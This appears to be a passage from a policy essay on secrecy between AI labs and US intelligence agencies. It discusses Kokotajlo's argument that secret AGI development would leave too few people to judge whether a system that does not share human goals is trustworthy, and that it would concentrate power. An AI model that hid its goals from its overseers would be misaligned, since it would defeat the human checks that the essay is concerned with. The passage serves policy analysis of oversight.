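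Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, described cooperation between the companies and the government as "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". He was not discussing the grounds for secrecy, but the phrase shows how easily the two aims are combined. Officials may classify information to protect national security but not commercial leadership.

None of these reasons would prevent the government from publishing how many models it had reviewed and how many it had held back. The number of invention secrecy orders is public, and it doesn't reveal how any of the inventions work.

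### Convergence, ordinary business or a mixture

One view is that the labs are moving towards classification. RUSI describes the "securitisation" of advanced AI, meaning that governments treat it as a threat so urgent that a small group may make decisions about it outside ordinary politics. Evidence for this view includes classified thresholds, restrictions by nationality and proposed clearances. The Congressional Research Service also reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs defence and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres. RUSI contrasts the American review with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand information and evaluate models, but under published legal powers.

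A second view is that this is mostly ordinary business secrecy with stronger security. RUSI itself traces staged releases back to OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and calls today's restricted releases the consolidation of a business model. The labs stopped describing their training methods years before the NSA began reviewing their models, and competition is enough to explain that decision. Their staff can also resign and take what they remember to a rival, as many of DeepMind's have done, whereas people who leave a classified programme need authorisation to take its secrets to a new employer.

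The second view is right about most of what the labs withhold, such as the size of a dataset or the cost of a training run. It does not explain the cryptographic findings or the models that officials have held back. A third view fits those cases better. It holds that a mixture of company secrecy and classification is forming, in which companies and officials keep secrets together without classification's checks.

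The mixture arises because a request is easier to make than a classification decision. Suppose an NSA official wants a lab to keep quiet about a discovery. The agency can classify its own analysis, but must then record a reason, a release date and the name of the person responsible. The lab's notes on the same mathematics remain ordinary company documents unless the government gains control of them. If the lab instead agrees to a request for silence, its notes carry no reason or release date, and nobody can appeal because no official has classified them. The official might even have asked to avoid embarrassment, which would be an improper reason to classify the notes.

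Companies have reasons to agree. RUSI notes that the government can be a large customer and that being one of its trusted partners may be commercially valuable. A company that refuses must also consider what else the government could do to it, as Anthropic discovered in June. Agreement lets the government keep information secret without the paperwork of classification, and it gives the company an official reason to withhold information it may have wanted to withhold anyway.

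This doesn't show that anyone is abusing the arrangement, and the NSA did warn the public about the cryptographic weaknesses. But if a later warning came too late, outsiders would have no record showing who delayed it.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose comparison with the Manhattan Project was half right, thinks the mixture could become very dangerous. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for months while using it to develop still stronger systems, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, competitors and a government order to stop.

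He argues that secrecy would leave only a few dozen people to check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and want to believe that their methods had worked, so he thinks they would probably trust a system that did not share their goals. Even if the system were trustworthy, that small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

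Kokotajlo also predicts that the company would tell the White House, even if its leaders cared only about themselves. He argues that a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The labs' cooperation with the NSA supports part of this prediction, that officials would know things the public did not. His expectation of secrecy fits the evidence less well, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not hidden that they have stronger models than the ones they sell.

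He proposes a compromise rather than full openness. Companies would publish the scores of their best internal models and a written argument for why those models were safe, and would let employees criticise that argument in public. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, but the weights would still be kept from terrorists. These proposals amount to applying the partial-release and confidential-reviewer tests on a very large scale.

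Kokotajlo used to think openness would be bad because announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard anyway, and that China would learn of the progress through spying.

That answer is weaker for rivals without an intelligence service. American labs probably spy on one another far less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so publication could tell a rival lab something new. An impressive score would help rivals raise money and choose what to work on, and wide access to a model would give them more chances to distil it. A careful lab might also lose its lead to a more reckless one.

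How much rivals would gain depends on what the leading lab publishes. Suppose a rival has four ideas, each equally likely to be the one that works, and needs three months to test each. If it tests them one after another, it will take seven and a half months on average to find the right one. If the leading lab names the right idea, the rival needs only three months, which is four and a half months less. If the lab publishes only its model's scores, the rival knows that something works but still has to find out what. The scores might persuade it to keep going after three failures, but that is a smaller benefit.

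Publishing scores and the case for a model's safety would therefore harm a lab much less than publishing its methods, provided the scores do not point to a particular method. Giving ten thousand researchers access is riskier. Monitoring would catch some attempts to copy the model, but a company could not vet that many people as thoroughly as its own staff.
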